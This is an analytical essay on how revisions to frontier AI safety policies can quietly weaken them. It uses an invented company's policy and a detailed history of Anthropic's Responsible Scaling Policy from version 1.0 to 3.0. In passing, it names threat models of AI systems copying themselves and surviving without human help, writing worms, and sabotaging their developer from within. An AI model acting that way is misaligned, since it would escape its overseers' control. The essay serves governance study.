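# Change control for AI safety commitments: how revisions of detail can weaken a policy

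## How an AI safety policy is built and how an edit can weaken it

An AI safety policy is a document in which a company that builds advanced AI models explains how it will test them for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and what it will do if it finds any. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. All three companies have revised their policies since first publishing them, Anthropic most often. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with such a policy. The companies wrote these policies voluntarily, though laws in the European Union and California now refer to them.

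A safety policy contains durable commitments, such as a promise not to release a model without adequate safeguards. Its implementation details are the tests, numbers and deadlines that determine what "adequate" means in practice. Companies expect to revise these details, and often should, because the science of testing AI models is young. But an edit to a detail can weaken a commitment without changing its wording.

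### Where the form came from

METR, then named ARC Evals, set out the idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* in September 2023. It asked developers to state which capabilities they could handle safely with their current protections, and at what point they would stop building or releasing more capable models. A good policy would cover limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. METR hoped this would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it too early to worry, since the policy would halt development only if tests found dangerous capabilities.

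Anthropic published the first policy on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's post. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic said that perhaps the most notable part of the policy was its commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its ability to build models outpaced its ability to follow its safety procedures. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* still named METR's proposal as a source in 2026.

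AI safety policies are built around if-then commitments. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form, in which safeguards Y must be in place if a model has capability X, and the company will delay deployment or development if it needs more time to build them. People who disagree about how soon X will arrive can still agree on the rule.

### From threshold to decision

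The Carnegie paper works through one case in detail, in which the capability threshold is a model that could coach a malicious person through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. A footnote gives rough figures. The person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, and the model gives them a better than 10 percent chance of success.

Nobody can run that experiment, so developers use substitutes. They might give volunteers laboratory tasks with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen, but more often they ask the model exam questions about biology and chemistry. Because the exam is much easier than the real task, a poor score is good evidence that the model falls short of the threshold, but a high score is only weak evidence that it has reached it. A score may also be too high because the model has memorised the answers, or too low because better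 prompting would have brought out more ability. A careful policy therefore leaves a buffer and calls for safeguards when tests suggest that the threshold is near.

Once a model reaches the trigger, the company has to show that users cannot extract the dangerous advice and that thieves cannot copy the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who holds the weights can remove the model's training to refuse. To test the safeguards against users, the company can hire a team to attack them and accept them only if the team fails. If the company cannot meet the standard, it should not deploy or even store the model.

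At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group then recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, describe the same chain in terms used by older high-risk industries. They say each risk threshold should have a matching safeguard threshold, and the company should explain why meeting the safeguard threshold keeps the remaining risk below a level it has stated in advance. When they scored the twelve policies, every company got less than 25 percent for stating that level. The policies often used words like "severe" and "acceptable" instead of measurable conditions. This matters for tracking revisions, because an edit can loosen a commitment only if the earlier text made it specific.

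### A small invented policy

Suppose a company named Larkfield publishes this:

> Larkfield will not release a model that could give a novice serious help with a biological weapon unless safeguards reliably block that help.
>
> 1. A model can give serious help if it scores 60% or more on our laboratory troubleshooting test.
> 2. We give the test to every new model, and to every new version of an old model, before release.
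> 3. The safeguards are a filter on the model's answers and a team that watches for suspicious accounts.
> 4. Safeguards are reliable if ten outside experts fail to get past them in 100 hours.
> 5. The safety officer decides whether a model meets these rules.
> 6. The board may suspend a rule during a national emergency.

The opening sentence is the durable commitment, and the six numbered rules are implementation details. If a model scores 70%, rule 1 requires Larkfield to build the filter, staff the monitoring team and survive 100 hours of attack before release. If Larkfield raises the threshold from 60% to 80%, it can release the same model immediately with no safeguards, without changing the opening sentence.

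An edit can act in at least seven places.

| Place | What it settles | Invented edit |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | When stronger safeguards become necessary | Larkfield raises the score in rule 1 from 60% to 80%. |
| Scope | Which models the rules cover | Larkfield exempts new versions of models it has already released. |
| Safeguard | What protection the company must have | Larkfield drops the team that watches for suspicious accounts. |
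| Standard of evidence | How much proof is enough | Larkfield cuts the experts' attack time from 100 hours to 10. |
| Timing | When the company must act | Larkfield allows itself 90 days after release to run the test. |
| Decision-maker | Who judges whether the company complies | Larkfield hands the decision from the safety officer to the head of product. |
| Exception | When the rules do not apply | Larkfield lets the board suspend a rule whenever a rival releases a similar model without safeguards. |

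AI safety policies have included exceptions from the beginning. In 2023, METR suggested that a developer could continue scaling if rivals' unchecked scaling posed unacceptable risks. The developer would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that it was invoking the exception and that its own scaling was no longer safe. An edit that removed this disclosure requirement but kept the exception would be easy to miss.

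The strength of the verb matters in every row. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compares successive versions of seven companies' policies and ranks the wording of commitments by strength. "Must", "will" and plain statements of practice rank highest, followed by "intend to" and "aim to", then "may" and "consider", and finally "recommend". A company can weaken a rule by changing one word. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies already use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development.

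### A test for weakening

Whether an edit weakens a policy depends on what the company may do before and after it. Write F(old) for all the conduct that the earlier text forbids, including failures to act such as skipping a test, and F(new) for all the conduct that the revised text forbids. Then:

- If F(new) is a strict subset of F(old), the edit weakens the policy. It permits something the old text forbade and forbids nothing new in exchange.
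- If F(old) is a strict subset of F(new), the edit tightens the policy.
- If the two sets are equal, the edit only rewords it.
- If each set contains something that the other lacks, the edit is mixed.

Whether an edit counts as weakening under this test doesn't depend on why it was made or whether it was a good idea. Suppose the questions in Larkfield's exam leak onto the web and a harmless model scores 75% from memory. Raising the threshold to 80% would let Larkfield release that model without safeguards it doesn't need. Larkfield would have a good reason for the edit, but it would still be a weakening edit. A harder exam would probably be a better fix, but the edit should be classified before its merits are debated.

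Many real edits are mixed. Suppose Larkfield raises the trigger to 80% and doubles the experts' attack time to 200 hours. The rules no longer cover a model that scores 70%, but a model that scores 85% and whose safeguards fail at hour 150 can no longer be released. Whether the public is safer depends on which of these models Larkfield is more likely to build, which the policy's text doesn't show. The handover from safety officer to head of product is formally mixed as well, since the safety officer's approval alone no longer permits a release. Most people would still call it a loosening, because they expect a head of product to approve releases more often. That judgment about incentives needs its own argument.

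Whether a revision counts as weakening also depends on the unit of comparison. A rewrite that deletes a promise to pause and adds a duty to publish reports contains a weakening edit if you compare clause by clause, but is mixed if you compare whole documents. Zhu compares individual commitments, and counts any that were strengthened in some respects and weakened in others as weakened, with a flag. Under that rule, 75 percent of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Leaving out the 54 flagged changes lowers the share to 70 percent, so the rule does not account for the result. Both percentages exclude the 173 new commitments Zhu found.

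### Why a "clarification" is hard to classify

The test requires knowing F(old), which is sometimes impossible. One threshold in an early version of Anthropic's policy required a success rate above 50% on tasks that would take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. The company listed five tasks "as examples and as placeholders" and warned that they would probably change a lot. In the forum thread *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a participant argued that the threshold had always referred to the general kind of task, not the five listed, but conceded that the language was confusing.

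Both readings are plausible, and they lead to different verdicts on the same later edit. If the five tasks were the rule, replacing them with harder ones permits conduct that the old text forbade. If the rule was the kind of task, a company can swap one set for another of equal difficulty without changing the policy. Outsiders can look for evidence of how the company applied the old text or what it told people at the time. Without such evidence, they can fairly say only that the edit weakens the policy on one reading and rewords it on the other. A clarification can still be useful because it makes the next edit easier to judge.

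Zhu uses a drafting convention to limit the problem. A list after "including" defines a rule's scope, so deleting an item counts as a material change, meaning one that alters what the commitment requires. A list after "for example" only illustrates the rule. The convention is sensible, but it depends heavily on words that a drafter may have chosen without much thought.

### How openly a company makes the edit

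Whether an edit loosens or tightens a rule is separate from how openly the company makes it. A company can loosen a rule publicly or tighten one without telling anyone. This section distinguishes four degrees of openness.

When an edit is announced and justified, the company states what changed, in which direction, and why. Meta's 2026 change log is a good example of a clear announcement. It records that the response to a "high" risk finding went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

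A change can be logged but described as minor. Microsoft had promised to discuss every six months how its policy might need to improve, and in 2026 it changed the interval to twelve months. Its change log describes this as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". That description is accurate and gives a reason, but it omits that the interval doubled.

Some changes to a policy are visible only in a redline, a copy that marks every insertion and deletion. Readers must work out for themselves which marks matter and whether they strengthen or weaken the policy. In the one redlined revision that Zhu traced in full, the redline showed all five material changes. In its prose notes, the company left out one of them and mentioned another without saying whether it strengthened or weakened the policy.

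An edit is *unlogged* when the company changes the text without publishing a record of the change. xAI issued five versions of its policy between February 2025 and June 2026 with no account of any revision. By late March 2025, Meta had replaced its policy file without changing the version number, so two people could hold different documents with the same label. The new file no longer covered models that merely match the most advanced ones.

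Zhu's categories are slightly different, but they give a rough idea of how common each is. Six companies published some account of eight revisions, which contained 392 material changes in total. The accounts identified 140 of these changes along with their direction. For another 134, they indicated only that something in the area had changed, and they left out the remaining 118. Weakened commitments lacked a full announcement 70 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for strengthened ones. The accounts entirely left out 33 percent of the weakened commitments and 30 percent of the strengthened ones, so the difference lies mostly in vague entries.

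These figures are less certain than they look. Language models did the first round of coding and all the independent checks, and no human other than Zhu coded the changes. The models disagreed mainly about whether an announcement was full or partial, and the 70-to-52 comparison depends on that distinction. Zhu also draws no conclusion about intent. People who write change logs may simply be more eager to describe what they have just built.

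### Change control

When edits slip through, the organisation lacks what engineers and regulators call change control, meaning rules on who may change an approved document or design, what evidence they need, who must approve the change and what record to keep. In a typical arrangement, someone proposes a change and gives reasons, a reviewer decides whether it is material, and a person with the authority to refuse it signs it off. The organisation keeps the old text, the new text and the reasons together so that somebody can reconstruct the decision years later.

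METR, which helped originate this kind of policy, asked in 2023 how a developer would make sure that changes to its policy "don't happen in a rushed or opaque way". METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for smaller developers, has a heading for the update process near the top. But change control requires someone with the power to refuse an edit, and neither a heading nor a change log provides that.

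Change control also has to set a baseline, the version with which reviewers compare a proposed change. Suppose Larkfield raises its trigger from 60% to 65%, then to 70%, 75% and 80%, in four revisions a few months apart. Each revision is only five points above the previous version and might pass as a minor recalibration. But the last one puts the trigger twenty points above the version the board first approved, and by then the model that scored 70% has long since been released without safeguards.

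## Anthropic's safety policy from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic published version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, version 2.0 in October 2024, and versions 2.1 and 2.2 in March and May 2025. Its main commitment, not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, stayed much the same. Its duty to pause if it fell behind also remained until the company rewrote the policy in 2026. Most of the details changed. Anthropic usually explained why, but it left a few changes out of its change log, including a change to one of the five headline commitments of version 1.0.

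### What version 1.0 required

In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) defined a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-2 covered existing models. A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic had to secure its systems to the ASL-3 standard before training such a model, and to add further protections before deploying it.

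That definition set a numerical threshold for replication, the 50 percent pass mark on expert-level tasks described earlier, but none for misuse. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries. The five sample tasks included building a fake copy of Anthropic's service that stole customers' access keys and writing a worm that spread to badly protected machines.

Anthropic promised to test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of scale that counts better training methods as well as more computing power. It also aimed for a sixfold buffer, so that a model would trigger the tests at one-sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. A model just below the trigger could therefore grow fourfold before its next test and still be at only two-thirds of the dangerous scale.

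The policy had some change control from the start. The board of directors had to approve revisions after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up to hold the company to account. If a model triggered a test and Anthropic decided that the test was too cautious, the company could write a new one, but the board had to approve the revised policy before training resumed.

### What version 2.0 loosened

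Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) replaced much of this. The table shows the main changes side by side and classifies each clause separately.

| Detail | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing interval | "every 3 months" | "Six months' worth of finetuning" and similar improvements | Weakening |
| Autonomous replication | "50% aggregate success rate" brings in ASL-3 | A "checkpoint" that brings in more testing | Weakening |
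| Safety margin | A buffer of "6x" | "Informal forecasts" of future test results | Weakening |
| Proof that a model is below a threshold | Specified tests, some of them placeholders | A general case built on threat models and tests | Mixed, and disputed |

The longer interval is the easiest change to classify, and nobody seems to dispute it. Under version 2.0, a new assessment is due after six months of improvements, and Anthropic should "ideally" finish it within about a month, so roughly seven months can pass between finished assessments without a breach.

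Anthropic had just missed the old deadline when it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. It admitted on its version-history page that its latest round of tests had finished three days late. It said the delay had let its teams improve their elicitation, which is the work of drawing out everything a model can do, and that it had lengthened the interval to avoid rushed work. A three-day overrun is a weak reason to add three months. Anthropic gave a better reason in the change log, where it said the old schedule pushed teams to test often instead of testing thoroughly and improving their methods. One critic thought six months was acceptable for the models of 2024 but worried about later ones, because more can change in a fixed interval as AI progress speeds up.

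The replication edit matters more. Under version 1.0, if a model passed half the tasks, Anthropic would have had to pause training until ASL-3 security was ready. Under version 2.0, the company tests such a model further and "aims" to have met the ASL-3 security standard or be close to it. Anthropic said it now believed that these abilities, at the levels it first considered, did not require ASL-3. That may well be right. Even in version 1.0, it thought an ASL-3 model was unlikely to survive in the real world or get past simple security measures. But the edit still weakens the policy, because it permits training that the old text forbade.

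Anthropic replaced the old trigger with a capability threshold for AI research. A model crosses it by fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, or by dramatically speeding up AI progress, defined as fitting two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 rate into one. Anthropic estimated that effective compute grew about 35-fold a year in that period, multiplying 4.2 for computing power, 2.8 for better algorithms and 3 for improvements after training. Two years of that growth in one year would be 35 squared, or roughly a thousandfold.

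This threshold doesn't restore the protection lost when the checkpoint replaced the old trigger. Anthropic treats the checkpoint as an earlier stage on the way to automated research, so a model that crossed the new threshold should already have set off the old trigger. But the company expected to require more at the new threshold than version 1.0 did at ASL-3, including security against state-level thieves and a strong argument about the risk that the model pursues goals of its own. Together, the two edits delay the requirements but are expected to make them stricter.

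### Fixed tests or a general case

The dispute over version 2.0 is mostly about how Anthropic must show that a model is safe enough to keep under ASL-2 safeguards. The company now has to identify the likely routes to harm, run tests that give strong evidence that the model lacks dangerous capabilities, show that a realistic attacker could not get more out of the model than the tests did, and informally forecast how results will change before the next round of testing. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the company has shown enough.

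Critics objected that version 1.0 was at least meant to tie its conditions to particular test results, while under version 2.0 the public had to trust the company's judgment. In the forum thread *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a participant answered that the old policy had not specified any test in full detail either. This is correct for misuse risks, because Anthropic was still developing those tests. It is less convincing for replication, because version 1.0 contained prompts, pass criteria and a budget of about $1,000 per attempt, though Anthropic called the tasks placeholders.

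The new approach is stricter in one respect, because Anthropic must act as though a model has crossed the threshold unless it can make the case that the model has not. Under version 1.0, a model that failed every listed test stayed at ASL-2 even if the evaluators were uneasy about it. In May 2025, the company applied ASL-3 protections to its model Claude Opus 4 under the new rule because it could not clearly rule out the need for them.

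The edit is mixed, and people disagree about its overall direction because they disagree about how honestly Anthropic will judge itself. The edit also weakened change control. Anthropic explained that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance. That is a fair practical point, but the company can now replace a hard test with an easy one without revising the policy, so a redline of the policy would not show the change.

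### Lapses and the rules that followed them

The late tests were one of four lapses that Anthropic reported alongside version 2.0. The company had also replaced the placeholder replication tasks without revising the policy, although it conceded that one reading of version 1.0 required a revision. Some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several answers. In one domain, the company had not explicitly designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer.

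Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. An employee who had worked on the revision was blunter about the elicitation gaps, saying that the tests had fallen well short of drawing out the model's abilities, but that the model was so far from the thresholds that better technique would probably not have brought it up to them.

In three of the four cases, Anthropic then removed or relaxed the rule it had failed to meet. It doubled the interval, dropped the fixed tasks and gave up the sixfold buffer, which it said nobody yet knew how to measure with confidence. For the elicitation gaps, it mainly promised to do better through systematic tracking. The company concluded from its review that it needed more flexible policies and better tracking of compliance.

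A company has good reason to change a rule that nobody can follow. A buffer that the company cannot measure protects no one, and keeping it in the policy would mislead readers. But a company that relaxes rules after missing them would leave much the same record whether the rules were bad or merely inconvenient. The public can at least ask which was the case here, because Anthropic disclosed the lapses itself.

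### What version 2.0 added

Version 2.0 also made parts of the policy stricter. Anthropic committed to writing a Capability Report on each model that needed full testing and a Safeguards Report on the model's protections. It would show both to the board and the trust before deployment and publish summaries. It also promised to tell the US government if a model needed more than ASL-2 protection. An outside reviewer would check about once a year whether the company had followed its main procedures, but not whether its judgments were sound.

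In version 1.0, Anthropic promised staff a channel for anonymous reports of non-compliance as part of reaching ASL-3. Version 2.0 also required the company to protect people who used the channel from retaliation and to send complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer to board members. The company could no longer use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns in public.

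The company also promised to record "any differences from the prior draft" in a change log. This rule has no exception for small edits. The log for version 2.0 didn't meet it, and Anthropic introduced the entries as only "the most notable changes".

### Changes under mild headings, and changes with no entry

One entry in that log has a heading that begins "Clarified ASL-3 and ASL-2 security threat models". In it, Anthropic disclosed that it had removed a commitment to protect ASL-2 models against distillation attacks, in which someone trains an imitation on a model's answers. It reasoned that models at this level were not yet dangerous enough for copying to matter. Anthropic explained the change below the heading, but "clarified" is the wrong word for removing a protection, which weakens the policy.

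According to the same entry, the company had clarified which attackers the ASL-3 standard covers. In version 1.0, Anthropic had promised that states could not steal the weights "without significant expense". Version 2.0 protects against less, because it puts state programmes that specifically target Anthropic out of scope. It is also more precise, and some readers welcomed the change because the new list names the groups it covers, where the old text referred broadly to "non-state attackers".

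At least two other changes have no clear entry in the log. In version 1.0, Anthropic promised to manage its "plans and finances" so that it could afford a pause in training. In version 2.0, it promised only to rehearse pauses and to "set expectations with internal stakeholders" about them. The log refers to changes to procedural commitments, but all its examples are additions.

The other change concerns rivals. In version 1.0, Anthropic said it could imagine loosening its rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards imminent global catastrophe. It would consult governments first and make its case in public as far as possible. But it said the fact that other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

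A footnote in version 2.0 lowers that bar. If another leading developer crosses a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so poses a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", reasoning that its own contribution to the danger would be small. It would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk, including from its own systems, and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI added a similar exception in April 2025.

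This edit adds duties, so formally it both strengthens and weakens the policy, but its main effect is to extend the exception from rogue actors to ordinary competitors. The practical difference may be small, since the board could always have amended the policy. Even so, an exception that lets a company respond to a rival's conduct is one of the first things an outside reader would want to know about, and the change log doesn't mention it.

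### The promise to define the next level

Version 1.0 left ASL-4 undefined, so Anthropic made what it called an iterative commitment. Before it first trained an ASL-3 model, it would define the abilities that made a model ASL-4 and the tests that would give warning of them. It would do the same for ASL-5 before training an ASL-4 model, and so on. Anthropic wanted rules to always exist for the next model without having to write them all in 2023.

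| Version | What Anthropic promised | What it told readers about the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | To define ASL-4 tests "before we first train ASL-3 models", and likewise for later levels | |
| 2.0 | To add ASL-4 capability thresholds, and assess a model against them before deploying it with ASL-3 abilities | No entry in the change log |
| 2.1 | To reconsider its capability thresholds whenever it upgrades its safeguards | The change log records the dropped promise, but the version-history page does not |
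| 2.2 | The same as in 2.1 | The policy reprints the 2.1 entry |

Anthropic dropped the general promise from its policy in October 2024. It first acknowledged this more than five months later, on 31 March 2025, when *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) recorded that the company had "decided not to maintain" the promise. On its version-history page, Anthropic described version 2.1 as "minor updates" and announced the new commitment to reconsider thresholds, but did not mention the commitment it replaced.

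Anthropic's reason was that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". This follows from the redesign in version 2.0, where each threshold has its own required safeguards. A model might need stronger security because of its research skills while its knowledge of biology stayed harmless, so "the next level" would have no single meaning. This explains why Anthropic might reword the promise, but not why it dropped the requirement to have warning tests ready before training, which it could have kept for each threshold separately.

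Whether version 2.1 weakened the promise depends on which earlier version it is compared with. Version 2.0 covered only the next level, while version 2.1 extended the duty to every future upgrade. It also added thresholds, including one for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state build biological or other unconventional weapons. A reviewer who compared only those two versions would probably say the edit strengthened the promise. Compared with version 1.0, the promise is weaker, even though the policy around it is better developed, because the deadline moved from before training to before deployment and the duty to publish warning tests was removed.

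Version 2.1 also weakened some requirements for the research threshold and strengthened others. Anthropic split the threshold into two: AI R&D-4 for automating an entry-level researcher, and AI R&D-5 for dramatic acceleration. It had previously said that it expected the first to need more than ASL-3 security, but it now required only ASL-3. It also committed to making a case about misaligned goals, replacing its statement that it "expected" to require one with "we will develop" one. The change log describes the edit as "additional detail".

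### What Obsolete alleged

The lost promise became news on 22 May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete, reported that the company had done this without publicly defining ASL-4, which it had promised in 2023 to do first.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which had changed how the levels worked. The spokesperson also denied that Anthropic could change its commitments at any time, citing the approval process through the board and the trust. After publication, the company added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who posts in a personal capacity, called the allegation false. He wrote that the policy specified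 the thresholds as CBRN-4 (for state weapons programmes) and AI R&D-4, and that the company had tested Claude Opus 4 against both before release.

Obsolete overstated its first claim, because the policy did include the thresholds. At least one critic who had repeated the story withdrew the criticism after learning of them. The newsletter correctly replied, however, that the 2023 promise had also covered warning tests. The tests that Anthropic ran before release and described in a report on the model are good evidence of careful work, but they don't show that the company had defined them before training, as version 1.0 required.

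Part of the confusion came from Anthropic's own labels. In version 2.1, the AI R&D-4 threshold required ASL-3 security and a written case about misalignment, with no mention of ASL-4 safeguards. Yet Hubinger counted it as an ASL-4 threshold, and so did Anthropic (2025) in a sabotage risk report it finalised that October. In the policy, Anthropic said only that it planned to add more information about ASL-4 safeguards later. Whether Anthropic had defined ASL-4 depended on whether one meant the thresholds, the tests or the safeguards.

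Obsolete also corrected its account of how openly Anthropic had acted, adding that a redline linked from the version-history page discussed the change. A reader pointed out that the log entry was at the very end of version 2.1. Anthropic had removed the promise without a log entry, then logged the removal inside the policy document, and never mentioned it in the summary that most people would read first.

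### The insider footnote

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) changed a footnote to the ASL-3 security standard eight days before the release of Claude Opus 4. The standard requires Anthropic to be highly protected against most attackers who try to steal a model's weights, including the company's own employees. The footnote specifies which employees this requirement doesn't cover.

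In versions 2.0 and 2.1 of its safety policy, Anthropic committed to addressing "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In version 2.2, it committed to addressing "basic insider risk" and excluded any insider who was either sophisticated or state-compromised. It defined sophisticated insiders by their access rather than their skill, as people who have persistent access to "systems that process model weights" or can request temporary access.

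The definitions of basic and sophisticated insiders overlap. A basic insider does not have access, while a sophisticated insider may only be able to request it. An employee who could request access but never has seems to fit both definitions. Under the policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive settles such ambiguities.

This edit weakens the policy on any reading, because Anthropic no longer has to guard against some people whom the old text covered. The company announced the direction of the change and gave reasons. The dispute is over its version-history page, which called the change "a minor revision".

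Anthropic's reasons come from its threat models, which are its accounts of how a catastrophe would happen. A model that reaches either of two thresholds requires ASL-3 security. The first threshold is the ability to help amateurs with weapons of mass destruction. Here Anthropic worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which it thought more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably defeats a model's refusals, than from theft. It thought the few employees able to steal the weights would barely change the total risk. The second threshold is AI R&D-4, where Anthropic feared that an AI system would sabotage the company from within, which requires no theft.

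This was a real change of view from version 1.0, in which Anthropic said that a stolen ASL-3 model would carry "a significant risk of catastrophe via weaponized misuse" and built its ASL-3 containment measures mainly around preventing theft. The company may have learned something in between, but the 2025 entry gives its new conclusion without the evidence for it.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubted that the edit was small. Nobody outside Anthropic knew how many employees had the relevant access or what counted as a system that processes weights, and on a natural reading the group could include a large share of the technical staff. He also disputed both threat models. Thieves might take a valuable model for commercial reasons and let it spread, and amateurs could then use it without safeguards. A model that can do a junior researcher's work could help a careless or hostile developer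 advance quickly. ASL-3 security has to hold until a model reaches the next threshold, so it must also protect models much stronger than the first one to need it.

His strongest objection concerns organised cybercrime groups and corporate spies, against which Anthropic still promised to be highly protected. These attackers commonly break into an employee's account and use that person's access. If the company's defences can't stop an employee with access from taking the weights, they seem unlikely to stop a criminal who has taken over that employee's account. Anthropic could answer that it detects hijacked accounts in other ways, but it hasn't addressed the point in its published reasoning.

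Greenblatt also thought the timing suggested that Anthropic might have been out of compliance. Its policy required ASL-3 security as soon as it could no longer rule out ASL-3 abilities, and a company that already met the old standard would have had less reason to lower it. He acknowledged that there could be innocent explanations, such as Anthropic having met the old standard with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep, or a late security review having exposed a gap that it covered until the edit took effect. Public information does not establish whether Anthropic was in compliance. Greenblatt gave the company credit for publishing the change, thought that other developers mostly had worse policies, and did not think the immediate danger was large.

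In reply, one commenter defended late changes in principle. A company that understands a risk poorly learns most about it as the decision approaches, and what it learns may show that a lower standard is enough. Under a voluntary policy, each company is supposed to follow its own best judgment, so an unbiased company would sometimes lower a standard at the last minute. The commenter granted that a biased company would do the same and that outsiders would struggle to tell the two apart. On this view, a voluntary policy is useful mainly because it shows how a company currently thinks about its trade-offs, and it provides less assurance than people suppose.

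Greenblatt answered that a safety policy is useful largely because people can criticise it before it applies. If a company changes the text days before relying on it, the public has no time to understand the change and push back. He didn't want to forbid such edits, but thought people should regard them as somewhat bad by default, especially when the company doesn't explain the timing. The commenter was sympathetic and suggested that companies commit to at least a short public comment period before a revision takes effect. Anthropic's policy required it to publish a revised text before the changes took effect, but set no minimum notice period.

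## Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. This time, Anthropic changed the durable commitments as well as the details. It removed its promise, still present in version 2.2, to hold back dangerous models until its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

In the new policy, Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. It therefore separated what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends to the whole industry, and said of the recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

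When it announced the rewrite, Anthropic described three further problems with the old design. First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models now passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing was weak evidence that the risk was high. Slower laboratory trials hadn't settled the matter, partly because stronger models were available by the time the trials finished. Second, governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic hoped. Third, the safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company to build alone. Anthropic could have defined those levels so that compliance was easy, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

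### What still binds the company

Version 3.0 has several layers, which bind Anthropic to different degrees.

| Layer | What Anthropic undertakes | How firmly it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Governance commitments | To protect staff who report breaches, and to hire an outside reviewer about once a year to check its procedures | Firm until the board amends the policy |
| Current protections | To keep ASL-3 protections, or better, on models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | Firm overall, though "specifics may change" |
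| Risk Reports | To publish an assessment of the overall risk from its models every three to six months | Firm on publishing, but no level of risk automatically stops a release |
| Commitments related to competitors | To delay development and deployment in two scenarios | Firm if Anthropic judges that the scenario applies |
| Frontier Safety Roadmap | To pursue dated goals in security, safeguards, alignment and policy | "Not hard commitments" |
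| Industry-wide recommendations | To promote them and use them in planning | No promise to follow them alone |

The rewrite keeps part of the promise to pause in its commitments related to competitors. These apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines for now by its earlier test for dramatic acceleration, two years of AI progress in one. If Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.

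Suppose instead that Anthropic and one careless rival both have highly capable models, the situation that worries most people about an AI race. Neither commitment requires a delay, because Anthropic isn't in the lead and not every competitor is safe. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have had to meet its own standard or invoke the exception for rivals' conduct. Uncertainty now also makes a required delay less likely, because both commitments depend on evidence about other companies that Anthropic admits it will often lack.

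Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, describe this as a change of starting point. The old policy began with strong safeguards that Anthropic could lower if competitors didn't match them, while the new one begins with weaker safeguards that Anthropic will strengthen if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Both policies could produce the same safeguards, but under the old one Anthropic had to take a visible step to proceed without strong ones.

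The new policy keeps some of that visibility. If Anthropic judges that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and justifies continuing partly on the grounds that other companies create risk anyway, it must discuss the comparison with those companies in a Risk Report and describe what it has done to press for regulation. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. The 2024 exception already required Anthropic to acknowledge the danger and lobby the government. The new policy keeps those duties and adds the two approvals.

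On its own, dropping the promise to pause weakens the policy. The revision as a whole is mixed, because version 3.0 also requires Anthropic to publish an overall risk assessment, which version 2.2 did not.

### Where two old requirements went

In earlier versions of its policy, Anthropic expected its most capable future models to need security against theft by states. Williams and Freund found that this standard, roughly Security Level 4 on the research organisation RAND's scale, now appears only in the industry-wide recommendations. In its own plans for the same threshold, Anthropic promises "moonshot" research into unusually strong security.

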